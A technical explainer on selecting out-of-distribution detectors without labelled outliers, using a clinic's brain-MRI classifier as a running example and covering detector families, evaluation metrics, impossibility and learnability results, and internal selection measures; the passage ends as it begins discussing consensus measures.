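# Choosing an out-of-distribution detector without labelled outliers

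## What is being chosen, and what information is available?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. The system is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as an image and returns one of a fixed set of labels. It returns a label even when none is right, often with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained to classify handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise.

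An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs beside the classifier and flags OOD inputs so that a person can look at them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods on photographs and found no single winner across datasets, so anyone deploying a detector has to choose one. Most people do not have examples of the inputs it should catch, so they cannot choose by testing each detector on them.

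Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built a benchmark around a classifier trained only on T1-weighted brain MRI scans to label each patient as cognitively normal or as having Alzheimer's disease. They collected scans for which its output should not be accepted without checking: T1-weighted scans from a scanner model absent from the training data, T2-weighted scans, CT scans, brains with stroke lesions or large tumours, and MRI scans of hearts and abdomens. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example of a more obvious mix-up, in which external-eye photographs, or even chest radiographs, enter a workflow meant for images of the retina.

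### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution the system learned from or that its developers built it for. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution, usually unknown in advance. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has almost none. This strict definition may exclude scans from a slightly different scanner because they overlap heavily with the training scans, though a clinic might still want to know about them.

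Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Under semantic shift, the correct label is not among the classifier's labels, as when the scan shows a tumour. Under covariate shift, the labels still apply but the inputs look different, as with the new scanner. Most research on OOD detection targets only semantic shift, which makes sense for ordinary photographs because a good classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurry picture. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where they say a model should predict only on inputs from exactly its training distribution. Gutbrod and colleagues also test whether detectors can pick out covariate-shifted scans, reasoning that scarce medical training data make it hard to build a classifier that copes with them.

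Before comparing detectors, the clinic has to decide whether scans from the new machine should be flagged. A detector that flags all of them is performing very well if they should be flagged, and raising many false alarms if they shouldn't.

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ is higher for more unusual inputs, and the detector flags $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Many papers use the opposite sign, so their scores must be multiplied by −1 to match this convention. Choosing the score is harder than setting the threshold $\lambda$, which takes only normal data. One can score held-out ID scans and set $\lambda$ so that, say, 5% of them lie above it.

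### Outlier detection is a different task

Outlier detection is the task of finding unusual points in a single unlabelled dataset. The clinic would face this task if it inherited an archive of ten thousand scans and suspected that some were corrupt or misfiled. It would have no clean training set, so "normal" would mean whatever most of the archive looks like. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) distinguishes outlier detection from related tasks by its access to all the observations at once. An OOD detector instead learns from ID data and then receives new inputs one after another.

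The names for these tasks are not used consistently. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that researchers use several of them interchangeably, and they reserve "anomaly detection" for training data that may include some abnormal samples. Yang and colleagues use the same term for detecting departures from a predefined normality. It is therefore safer to go by the data a method starts from than by the name its authors give the task.

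Research on choosing detectors without labels began with outlier detection, the task addressed in *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu, 2022). *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same approach to OOD detection and argued that the earlier tools do not transfer directly. Outlier detectors mostly handle tables and time series, and they are fitted to data that already contains outliers. OOD detectors mostly handle images and are fitted to ID data alone, so a selector has to consider both the training set and the incoming data.

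### Three families of detector

The cheapest detectors reuse the classifier's own confidence. For each class $i$ a neural classifier computes a number $f_i(x)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline takes the largest probability and flips its sign:

$$S(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

This leaves nothing to set beyond the classifier itself. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information in a score called the energy:

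$$S(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}.$$

Liu and colleagues show a normal input and a photograph of a house number, both given to a classifier of everyday objects. The largest softmax probabilities were almost the same, at 1.00 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The energy formula does not fix the temperature $T$, although they present the score as parameter-free.

A second family measures distance. The layers before a network's output turn each image into a vector of features $\phi(x)$, and an unusual image should land far from the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the training data vary along it,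 to the nearest cloud:

$$S(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The user must decide which layers to take features from, how to weight them, and how large a perturbation to add to the image beforehand. The perturbation tends to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, adding the perturbation and combining several layers raised the share of OOD images detected from 54.5% with the plain score to 96.4%.

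Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked the Gaussian assumption with a normality test, and the features failed it. Their alternative drops the assumption. It rescales each feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

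The remaining choice is $k$. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for one image dataset and 200 for another.

For tables of numbers, such as a patient's age and laboratory results, older methods work directly on the columns. Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, picks a column at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats until each point stands alone or the tree reaches a height limit. Unusual points separate after few cuts. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts over many random trees and $c(n)$ the typical number for a sample of $n$ points, then

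$$S(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}.$$

The settings to choose are the number of trees, the number of rows sampled for each tree, and the random seed. Weka's *IsolationForest*, a Java implementation, defaults to 100 trees and 256 rows per tree.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares densities instead. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, define a point's local density $\mathrm{lrd}_k$ as the inverse of its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with some smoothing of very short distances. A point $p$ with neighbours $N_k(p)$ then scores

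$$S(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)}.$$

The LOF value is close to 1 for a point deep inside a cluster. It rises when a point's surroundings are sparser than those of its neighbours, so LOF can detect a point just outside a tight cluster even when ordinary points in looser clusters are further apart. LOF's only setting is $k$, and Zhao and colleagues cite up to tenfold differences in performance on some datasets from changing $k$ alone.

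For that reason, "LOF" alone is too coarse a choice. Zhao and colleagues choose among candidates, where a candidate is a detector paired with fixed values for all its settings, such as LOF with $k=10$. They pick from a finite list drawn up in advance, because settings like $T$ can take infinitely many values.

### Measuring a candidate

Suppose someone did have labelled outliers. Six scans, with invented scores, are enough to show what the standard measures compute.

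| Scan | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 brain scan A | ID | 1 |
| T1 brain scan B | ID | 2 |
| T1 brain scan C | ID | 6 |
| Brain with stroke lesion | OOD | 3 |
| CT scan of a brain | OOD | 5 |
| MRI scan of a heart | OOD | 9 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. This example has nine pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The heart scores higher than all three normal scans, and the CT scan and the stroke scan each score higher than two, so the AUROC is seven out of nine, or 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC stays the same if you swap the two classes and reverse the sign of the scores.

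Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. Going down the list from the highest score, we note at each OOD input what share of the inputs so far are OOD, and AP is the average of these shares. They are 1/1 at the heart, 2/3 at the CT scan and 3/4 at the stroke scan, so AP is 0.81. AP depends on how rare outliers are, so an AP figure means little without the share of outliers in the test data. If ten normal scans had each of the scores 1, 2 and 6, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but AP would fall to 0.47.

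Both measures average over thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags. A common summary is FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Catching at least 95% of three outliers means catching all three, so the threshold must drop to 3, and one in three normal scans is flagged. If ID is positive, FPR95 is the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. The threshold must then be just above 6, and the detector misses two of the three outliers.

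Published figures use both conventions. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, but the first version of their benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted ID as positive. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also count ID as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues name OOD as the positive class but define FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified, which fits the convention that counts ID as positive.

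A selector can look good merely because its candidates are good, so studies of selection also need to measure regret, which is the performance of the best candidate on a dataset minus that of the selected one. If the best available AUROC is 0.95 and the selected candidate reaches 0.78, the regret is 0.17.

### Why cross-validation fails

To choose an ordinary classifier, we measure each model's error on held-out labelled data and keep the model with the lowest error. Cross-validation repeats this over several splits. Both methods require held-out examples for measuring every kind of mistake. A clinic with only normal scans can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses an abnormal scan. The clinic can't choose by false alarm rate alone, because it can adjust each detector's threshold until every rate is 5%.

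Sun and colleagues ran five detectors on one trained classifier, so its accuracy was 94.21% in every case, and they set every threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Ordinary validation would not have distinguished the five, yet the average share of OOD images they missed ranged from 58% for maximum softmax probability to 29% for nearest neighbours. The ranking also depended on the outliers. The Mahalanobis detector missed 9% of house-number images, while nearest neighbours missed 28%. On photographs of places, Mahalanobis missed 84% and nearest neighbours missed 48%.

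The candidate detectors also have no common loss to compare. Candidate classifiers all minimise an error in the same units, but an energy is a sum over logits, a Mahalanobis score is a squared distance and LOF is a ratio near 1. Zhao and colleagues say the problem is so hard because it has neither labels nor a common objective. Without some assumption about the outliers, it is provably impossible to rank the candidates using only ID data.

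Benchmark builders avoid the difficulty by supplying outliers. For two of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 OOD images from 20 categories for tuning and excluded those categories from the test. Some earlier studies had tuned on the test images themselves. Lee and colleagues object that tuning on OOD samples is often impossible in practice because nobody has access to them beforehand. A handful of real outliers would be of limited help to the clinic because, as Zhao and colleagues note, known outliers may not cover the types that appear after deployment. Choosing the winner of a public benchmark is also risky, because Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that results from natural images did not carry over.

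### Four situations

What the clinic can do instead depends on what data it holds.

Before the system goes live, the team may have only in-distribution (ID) data. They can use it to set thresholds, examine how each candidate detector's scores are distributed on normal scans, and make artificial outliers by altering scans or holding out one of the known classes. Any claim about real outliers assumes that they resemble the artificial ones.

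After a month of operation, the clinic also has an unlabelled sample of scans from deployment. Yang and colleagues observe that such data are essentially free to collect and match the conditions of use much better than outliers collected offline. The clinic does not know which of these scans are OOD, or how many. If none are OOD, the sample contains no information about detection.

The inherited archive is a single unlabelled dataset that contains outliers, so one can compare the candidate detectors' scores on them. But there is no clean reference set for estimating a false alarm rate, and the outliers affect the detectors' fit. The approach also assumes that outliers are a minority.

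Any of these may come with labelled past datasets, for instance brain scans from other hospitals with the outliers already marked. Running every candidate on every past dataset gives a performance matrix, a table with one row per dataset and one column per candidate. A learned selector uses this matrix to predict which candidate will do best on the new data. Zhao and colleagues combine such a matrix with a single contaminated dataset. Qin and colleagues combine one with ID training data and an unlabelled test set that mixes ID and OOD inputs. In both cases the labels cover only the past datasets, and they help only to the extent that the new dataset resembles some of those.

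## Why is the choice hard, and how much depends on it?

Choosing the wrong detector can make detection much worse. Qin and colleagues measured 11 detectors on many pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The rows below compare two of them, the Mahalanobis detector and Openmax. Openmax finds a centre for each class in the space of logits, models how far correctly classified inputs lie from it, and turns unusually large distances into a score for an extra "unknown" class. The OOD images in both rows come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The ID data are either ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. AUROC is in percent in the rest of this section, so 50 is chance.

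| ID data | Openmax | Mahalanobis | Regret of Openmax | Regret of Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.65 | 61.18 | 0 | 32.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.08 | 99.63 | 5.55 | 0 |

Openmax was the best of all 11 detectors in the first row and Mahalanobis was the best in the second, so each one's regret in the other row is the difference between their two scores. Always using Openmax would give an average regret of 2.8 points over the two tasks, compared with 16.2 for always using Mahalanobis.

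On Fashion-MNIST, the 5.55-point gap between Openmax and Mahalanobis amounts to a sixteenfold difference in error rate. Openmax puts 5.92% of the pairs of one normal and one OOD image in the wrong order, and Mahalanobis 0.37%.

An independent benchmark supports the ImageNet row. Zhang and colleagues report average scores of 89.26 for Openmax and 74.25 for Mahalanobis over iNaturalist and two other OOD collections. Qin and colleagues' averages over the same collections are 90.55 and 73.83. However, the nearest-neighbour detector scores 90.18 in one benchmark and 59.44 in the other, presumably because the two teams used different classifiers, values of $k$ or feature scaling. A published score therefore applies to one implementation of a detector and may not transfer to another of the same name.

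### No detector wins everywhere

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark shows the same reversals on a larger scale. It divides OOD images into "near" (hard) and "far" (easy) groups. Results for three of the detectors it tests appear below, with the near result first. ASH, published in 2023, removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing a score. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

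| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

Each of the three detectors beats the other two on one of the near groups. ASH trails nearest neighbours by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but leads them by 7 on ImageNet. Random variation between training runs is far too small to explain the CIFAR-10 gap, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.20 and 1.04 points.

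These comparisons change the classifier, the ID data and the outliers together. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) includes a comparison that changes only the outliers. The ID data are always Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and both detectors use the likelihood that the same generative model assigns to an image. The first detector flags images with low likelihood, and the second corrects the likelihood for how easily the image compresses. The corrected likelihood scores much higher on handwritten digits (93.2 against 16.5) but much lower on random noise (49.0 against 100). The ID data alone therefore could not show which detector to use.

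A setting that helps a detector on one set of OOD images can also hurt it on another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the 32 directions in feature space that best suited one set of OOD images. This raised its AUROC on that set but lowered it significantly on textures and iNaturalist.

### Why ID data alone cannot rank detectors

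These reversals are unavoidable. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal scans, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sets of inputs that detectors A and B flag. The clinic has set both thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate, so $P(R_A)=P(R_B)=0.05$. Each detector flags some inputs that the other does not.

If every OOD scan falls among the inputs that only A flags, A catches all of them and B catches none. If they all fall among the inputs that only B flags, the reverse is true. The normal scans are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only normal scans makes the same choice in both, and in one case that choice misses every outlier. If the rule instead picks A at random with probability $q$, its expected detection rate is $q$ in the first case and $1-q$ in the second, so the lower of the two rates is never above one half. More normal scans would not help, because the argument holds even if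 the clinic knows $P$ exactly.

These outliers sit where normal scans also occur, which a strict definition of OOD rules out. The problem is worse for outliers that meet the strict definition, because a false alarm rate does not depend on how a detector treats inputs that never occur in normal data. Two detectors can give identical scores to every normal scan but differ on every CT scan, and then no statistic of their scores on normal scans can separate them.

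The reversal also affects AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose brightness and brain volume vary independently among normal scans, each following a bell curve, and that A gives higher scores to brighter scans and B to larger brains. If the outliers are three standard deviations above average in brightness and three below in volume, A has an AUROC of 99.9 and B has 0.1. The figures swap if the outliers are three standard deviations below average in brightness and three above in volume.

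If $Q$ is the distribution of the outliers, the difference between the two detection rates is

$$Q(R_A)-Q(R_B)=Q(R_A\setminus R_B)-Q(R_B\setminus R_A).$$

Choosing A is right exactly when this quantity is positive. Every selection rule therefore makes an assumption about the outliers, stated or not. The assumption can be fairly modest, because the clinic only needs to know which of the two regions where A and B disagree contains more outliers. How outliers are spread over the inputs where A and B agree doesn't affect the choice.

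*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that any score that gives the same value to many different inputs does no better than guessing on some OOD distributions, even if its designer knew $P$ perfectly. In the paper's example, the normal data form a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud and the detector flags points of low density. Density in such a cloud depends only on distance from the centre, so outliers that all lie on one diagonal line but have the same distribution of distances as the normal data also have exactly the same distribution of scores.

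### What "no free lunch" does and does not imply

Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of a universally best detector to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under that theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The two-region argument supports a narrower claim about detectors. If two detectors have the same false alarm rate and each flags some inputs that the other accepts, each outperforms the other on some possible OOD distribution.

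Detectors can still differ in their average performance over all possible outliers. If there are $N$ possible inputs and an outlier is equally likely to be any of them, a detector that flags the set $R$ has an expected detection rate of $|R|/N$, the share of possible inputs that it flags. Between two detectors with the same false alarm rate, the one that flags more inputs therefore has the higher average. This average has little practical use, though. Nearly all possible images look like television static, for example, so averaging over them amounts to testing on static.

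Some candidates may also be worse than others. If A flags everything that B flags and more, at the same false alarm rate, A is at least as good whatever the outliers are. The theorem also gives no information about how large the regret will be on the outliers a clinic actually meets.

### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner that sees only ID data can succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gave a longer treatment that also covers AUROC. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of detectors a learner may return, and let $R_D(h)$ be the error of detector $h$ on a mixture $D$ of ID and OOD data. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $\mathbf A$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples, satisfies

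$$\mathbb E\big[R_D(\mathbf A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_D(h)\big]\le\epsilon(n)$$

for every allowed mixture $D$, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm has to approach the best detector in its set. That detector may itself be poor.

Detection is not learnable if every mixture is allowed, including those where ID and OOD data overlap, and $\mathcal H$ contains two detectors that divide the inputs differently. A clinic's list of candidates nearly always contains two such detectors.

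Even when overlap is forbidden, detection is unlearnable if three conditions all hold: $\mathcal H$ has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many ways its members can divide a set of points); for every possible input, some member flags it; and some member accepts infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success, so this result shows how much the missing outliers matter.

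The positive results depend on restricting the possible distributions. If only finitely many ID distributions can arise and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

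If A and B are the only candidates, the two-region example fails this condition because neither handles both kinds of outlier. A third detector, C, could flag everything that A or B flags. If the disputed inputs never occur in normal data, C has the same false alarm rate as the others and the condition holds. If they do occur, C raises more false alarms and the conflict remains. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally, and that different scenarios need different algorithms.

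Some of the negative results come from requiring a single rate $\epsilon(n)$ for all distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of them become positive under a weaker, non-uniform requirement, which lets the rate depend on the distribution. But this doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because both kinds of outlier occur with the same normal scans, and no number of extra normal scans can distinguish them.

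### A better model of normal data need not detect better

Using only ID data, a developer can fit several models of the probability density of normal scans, keep the one that gives held-out normal scans the highest likelihood, and flag inputs to which it assigns a low density. This rule is appealing because its candidates share a measurable loss, which most sets of candidates lack.

It fails even in one dimension. Li and colleagues take normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1, and model the normal data as a bell curve centred on $\mu$. Working their example out for three values of $\mu$, and adding outliers on the opposite side, gives these figures:

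| Model's centre $\mu$ | Average log-likelihood of normal data | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.92 | 92 | 50 |
| 0 | −1.42 | 86 | 86 |
| 1 | −1.92 | 50 | 92 |

The correct model, $\mu=0$, has the highest likelihood and is a reasonable detector on both sides, but it is not the best on either. The two wrong models fit the normal data equally badly, but where the outliers are determines which one detects well and which one performs at chance.

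The effect also appears with real image features. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian distributions used by the Mahalanobis detector to features of ImageNet photographs, then worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix towards the identity. Detection steadily improved as the fit got worse.

Interest in the problem grew out of a surprising failure, in which a density model trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*). Researchers disagree about why this happens. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the region of highest density need not contain most of the data. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads,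 but nearly every actual sequence has about 75 heads. On this view, a detector should flag images whose density is either unusually low or unusually high.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the fitted models instead. They agree that a wrong model may detect outliers better than the true one if outliers can occur where normal data also occur. To show this, they treated one trained density model as the true distribution and fitted a second model to 40,000 images drawn from it. The second model fitted the normal data worse, but with photographs of celebrities as outliers it had an AUROC of 98, against 96 for the true density. But they think it more plausible that real image collections do not overlap, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. Such outliers have zero density under the true distribution, so a perfect model would separate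 them from normal data without error.

Even then, a tiny error can ruin detection. They consider a million equally likely normal images and a model that wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image then has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each normal image slightly less, so the AUROC drops from 100 to 0. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, a difference that someone comparing models by held-out likelihood could easily overlook.

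Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a perfect model would not be enough. Density depends on how one records the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the input $x$, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1},$$

where the last factor measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, though the scan itself is the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable $f$ can give the points almost any ranking by density. Their proof needs continuous inputs and a density above zero everywhere in a convex space. In two or more dimensions, another choice of $f$ can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

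Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any such change, so the result does not apply to outliers that lie wholly outside the normal data. Le Lan and Dinh answer that any Gaussian noise in the images, however slight, makes the density positive everywhere. The dispute is over whether outliers can ever occur in normal data, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede nobody can test. For the clinic, the answer probably depends on the type of outlier, because scans from a new scanner overlap with the old ones and heart scans do not. Held-out likelihood is an unsafe way to choose a detector on either account.

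Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is to score each input by the density of normal data divided by the density of a chosen background distribution. Re-expressing the data in different coordinates does not change this ratio. Choosing the background also requires the user to state a guess about the outliers. A plain density score already contains such a guess, because it equals the ratio with a uniform background in whatever coordinates the data came in.

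### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the usual detectors share a deeper fault, which choosing among them can't fix, because they measure the wrong things. Softmax and energy scores measure doubt about which known label fits, and other detectors measure distance from the training features. Neither measures whether an input comes from another distribution. A classifier that has only learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them.

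Their experiments show both failures. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 53.7. Another test used ImageNet photographs that fit several labels at once. These are normal inputs, but the classifier gives them low confidence, and confidence-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of ID images missed over 60% of the OOD images on average.

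Regret measures only how far the chosen detector falls short of the best candidate on the list. If every candidate uses the same features and those features do not distinguish the outliers, a selector can achieve zero regret with a useless monitor. Li and colleagues estimated the best performance the features allow by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real user could do. For their largest network, on a difficult set of unfamiliar objects, even that classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. The best ordinary detector did worse still, so better selection and better candidates could both have improved detection.

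The title of their paper overstates the evidence in one respect, because distance and uncertainty often work as stand-ins for being out of distribution, though imperfect ones. ASH's 95.74 on the far ImageNet group is an example. They work when outliers happen to produce unusual responses in the classifier, which is again an assumption about the outliers.

### Real outliers are not arbitrary

In the impossibility arguments, outliers can fall anywhere, including where the clinic's chosen detector does worst. Real outliers have causes, such as someone sending a CT scan to the wrong queue or the hospital buying a new scanner. These causes produce only a small part of all conceivable images, so a detector that does badly on the rest may do no harm.

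Benchmark results provide some evidence of this regularity. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, which did very well in its inventors' own test. It lost to plain maximum softmax probability by 12 to 34 points on the near and far groups of all four ID datasets. If outliers were arbitrary, it should have won on at least one of these groups. Dropping it looks safe for ordinary photographs, but researchers picked these OOD sets from public image collections, and rankings on natural images have already failed to carry over to medical ones.

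An assumption can therefore be reasonable without being provable, and it is easier to examine once someone has written it down. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath recommend specifying which outliers matter before comparing detectors. A radiology department can do some of this from experience, because it knows which other scanners and body parts share its network and can ask whether a candidate detector would flag those images. Such a list offers less protection against a software fault that nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues doubt that a representative set of outliers is realistic in many settings, such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs differ each time.

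## Can the detectors' own scores show which one is best?

An internal measure is a statistic computed from the inputs and the candidates' outlier scores, without labels. The user computes it for every candidate and picks the candidate with the best value. Researchers developed most internal measures for outlier detection, so they suit the clinic's inherited archive, where every candidate can score the same ten thousand scans. If these measures worked well, the clinic would need neither artificial outliers nor labelled past datasets.

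Measures based on the detectors' own scores have mostly worked badly on large, varied lists of candidates. Each measure assumes something about outliers, and the results of some measures also depend on which other candidates are on the list.

### Judging each candidate by itself

Stand-alone measures look at one candidate at a time. In 2017 Nguyen and colleagues suggested borrowing the indices that statisticians use to judge clusterings. The idea is that a good detector gives outliers high scores and normal points low ones, with a clear gap between them. The Xie-Beni index takes the $o$ highest of $n$ scores as one group, $C_o$, with mean $c_o$, and the rest as a second group, $C_i$, with mean $c_i$:

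$$\mathrm{XB} = \frac{\sum_{j\in C_o}(s_j-c_o)^2+\sum_{j\in C_i}(s_j-c_i)^2}{n\,(c_o-c_i)^2}.$$

The numerator is the spread within the groups and the denominator grows with the distance between them, so lower is better.

The six scans from the earlier example had scores of 1, 2 and 6 (normal) and 3, 5 and 9 (outliers). With $o=3$, the high group is 5, 6 and 9, and the index is 0.08. Suppose a second detector gives every normal scan a score of 10 and every outlier a score of 1. Its index is 0, the best possible value, but its AUROC is also 0, compared with 0.78 for the first detector. The index measures how cleanly the scores split, regardless of which scans are on each side. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, point out that even a detector that assigned zeros and ones at random would do well on the index.

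The index also depends on the shape of the score scale. Cubing the first detector's six scores leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but raises the index from 0.08 to 0.30. This complicates comparison when the candidates include squared distances, density ratios and sums over logits.

*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses a similar measure, which compares scores within and between the flagged and unflagged groups. It argues that optimising this measure minimises false positives and false negatives together. The reversed detector above shows that this is true only if the high-scoring group contains the outliers. The paper uses the measure to tune the settings of detectors for graphs (networks of linked items), which is a narrower task than choosing among unrelated detectors.

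IREOS (Internal, Relative Evaluation of Outlier Solutions), which Marques and colleagues proposed in 2015, checks the scores against the inputs themselves. For each point $x_j$, the user trains a classifier to separate that single point from all the others and records how easily it does so, $p(x_j,\gamma)$. The setting $\gamma$ controls how flexible the classifier's boundary is. The candidate's scores become weights $w_j$, close to zero for points it considers normal, and the measure is the weighted average of separability over $m$ values of $\gamma$:

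$$\mathrm{IREOS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\frac{\sum_j p(x_j,\gamma_l)\,w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

IREOS scores a candidate highly if the points it flags are easy to isolate. This assumes that each outlier is far from other points. If one software fault corrupted 30 scans in the same way, each would have 29 near-copies and would be hard to isolate. IREOS can allow for such clumps, but only if the user supplies a clump size.

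Mass-volume and excess-mass curves, which Nicolas Goix proposed for this purpose in 2016, ask how compact a region the detector needs to hold most of the data. With higher scores meaning more unusual, the mass-volume curve is

$$\mathrm{MV}(\alpha)=\min_u \mathrm{Vol}\{x: S(x)\le u\}\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb P_n(S\le u)\ge\alpha,$$

where $\mathbb P_n$ is the share of the data and $\alpha$ runs from 0.9 to 0.999. Smaller is better. The excess-mass curve charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume, and larger is better:

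$$\mathrm{EM}(t)=\max_u\big[\mathbb P_n(S\le u)-t\,\mathrm{Vol}\{x:S(x)\le u\}\big].$$

Choosing the detector with the smallest mass-volume value is equivalent to choosing the one that, at a false alarm rate of $1-\alpha$, best detects outliers spread evenly over the input space. For images, nearly all such outliers look like television static.

### Judging candidates by agreement

Consensus measures compare the candidate detectors with one another. They assume that good detectors resemble each other because they all approximate the same truth, while bad ones make different errors.

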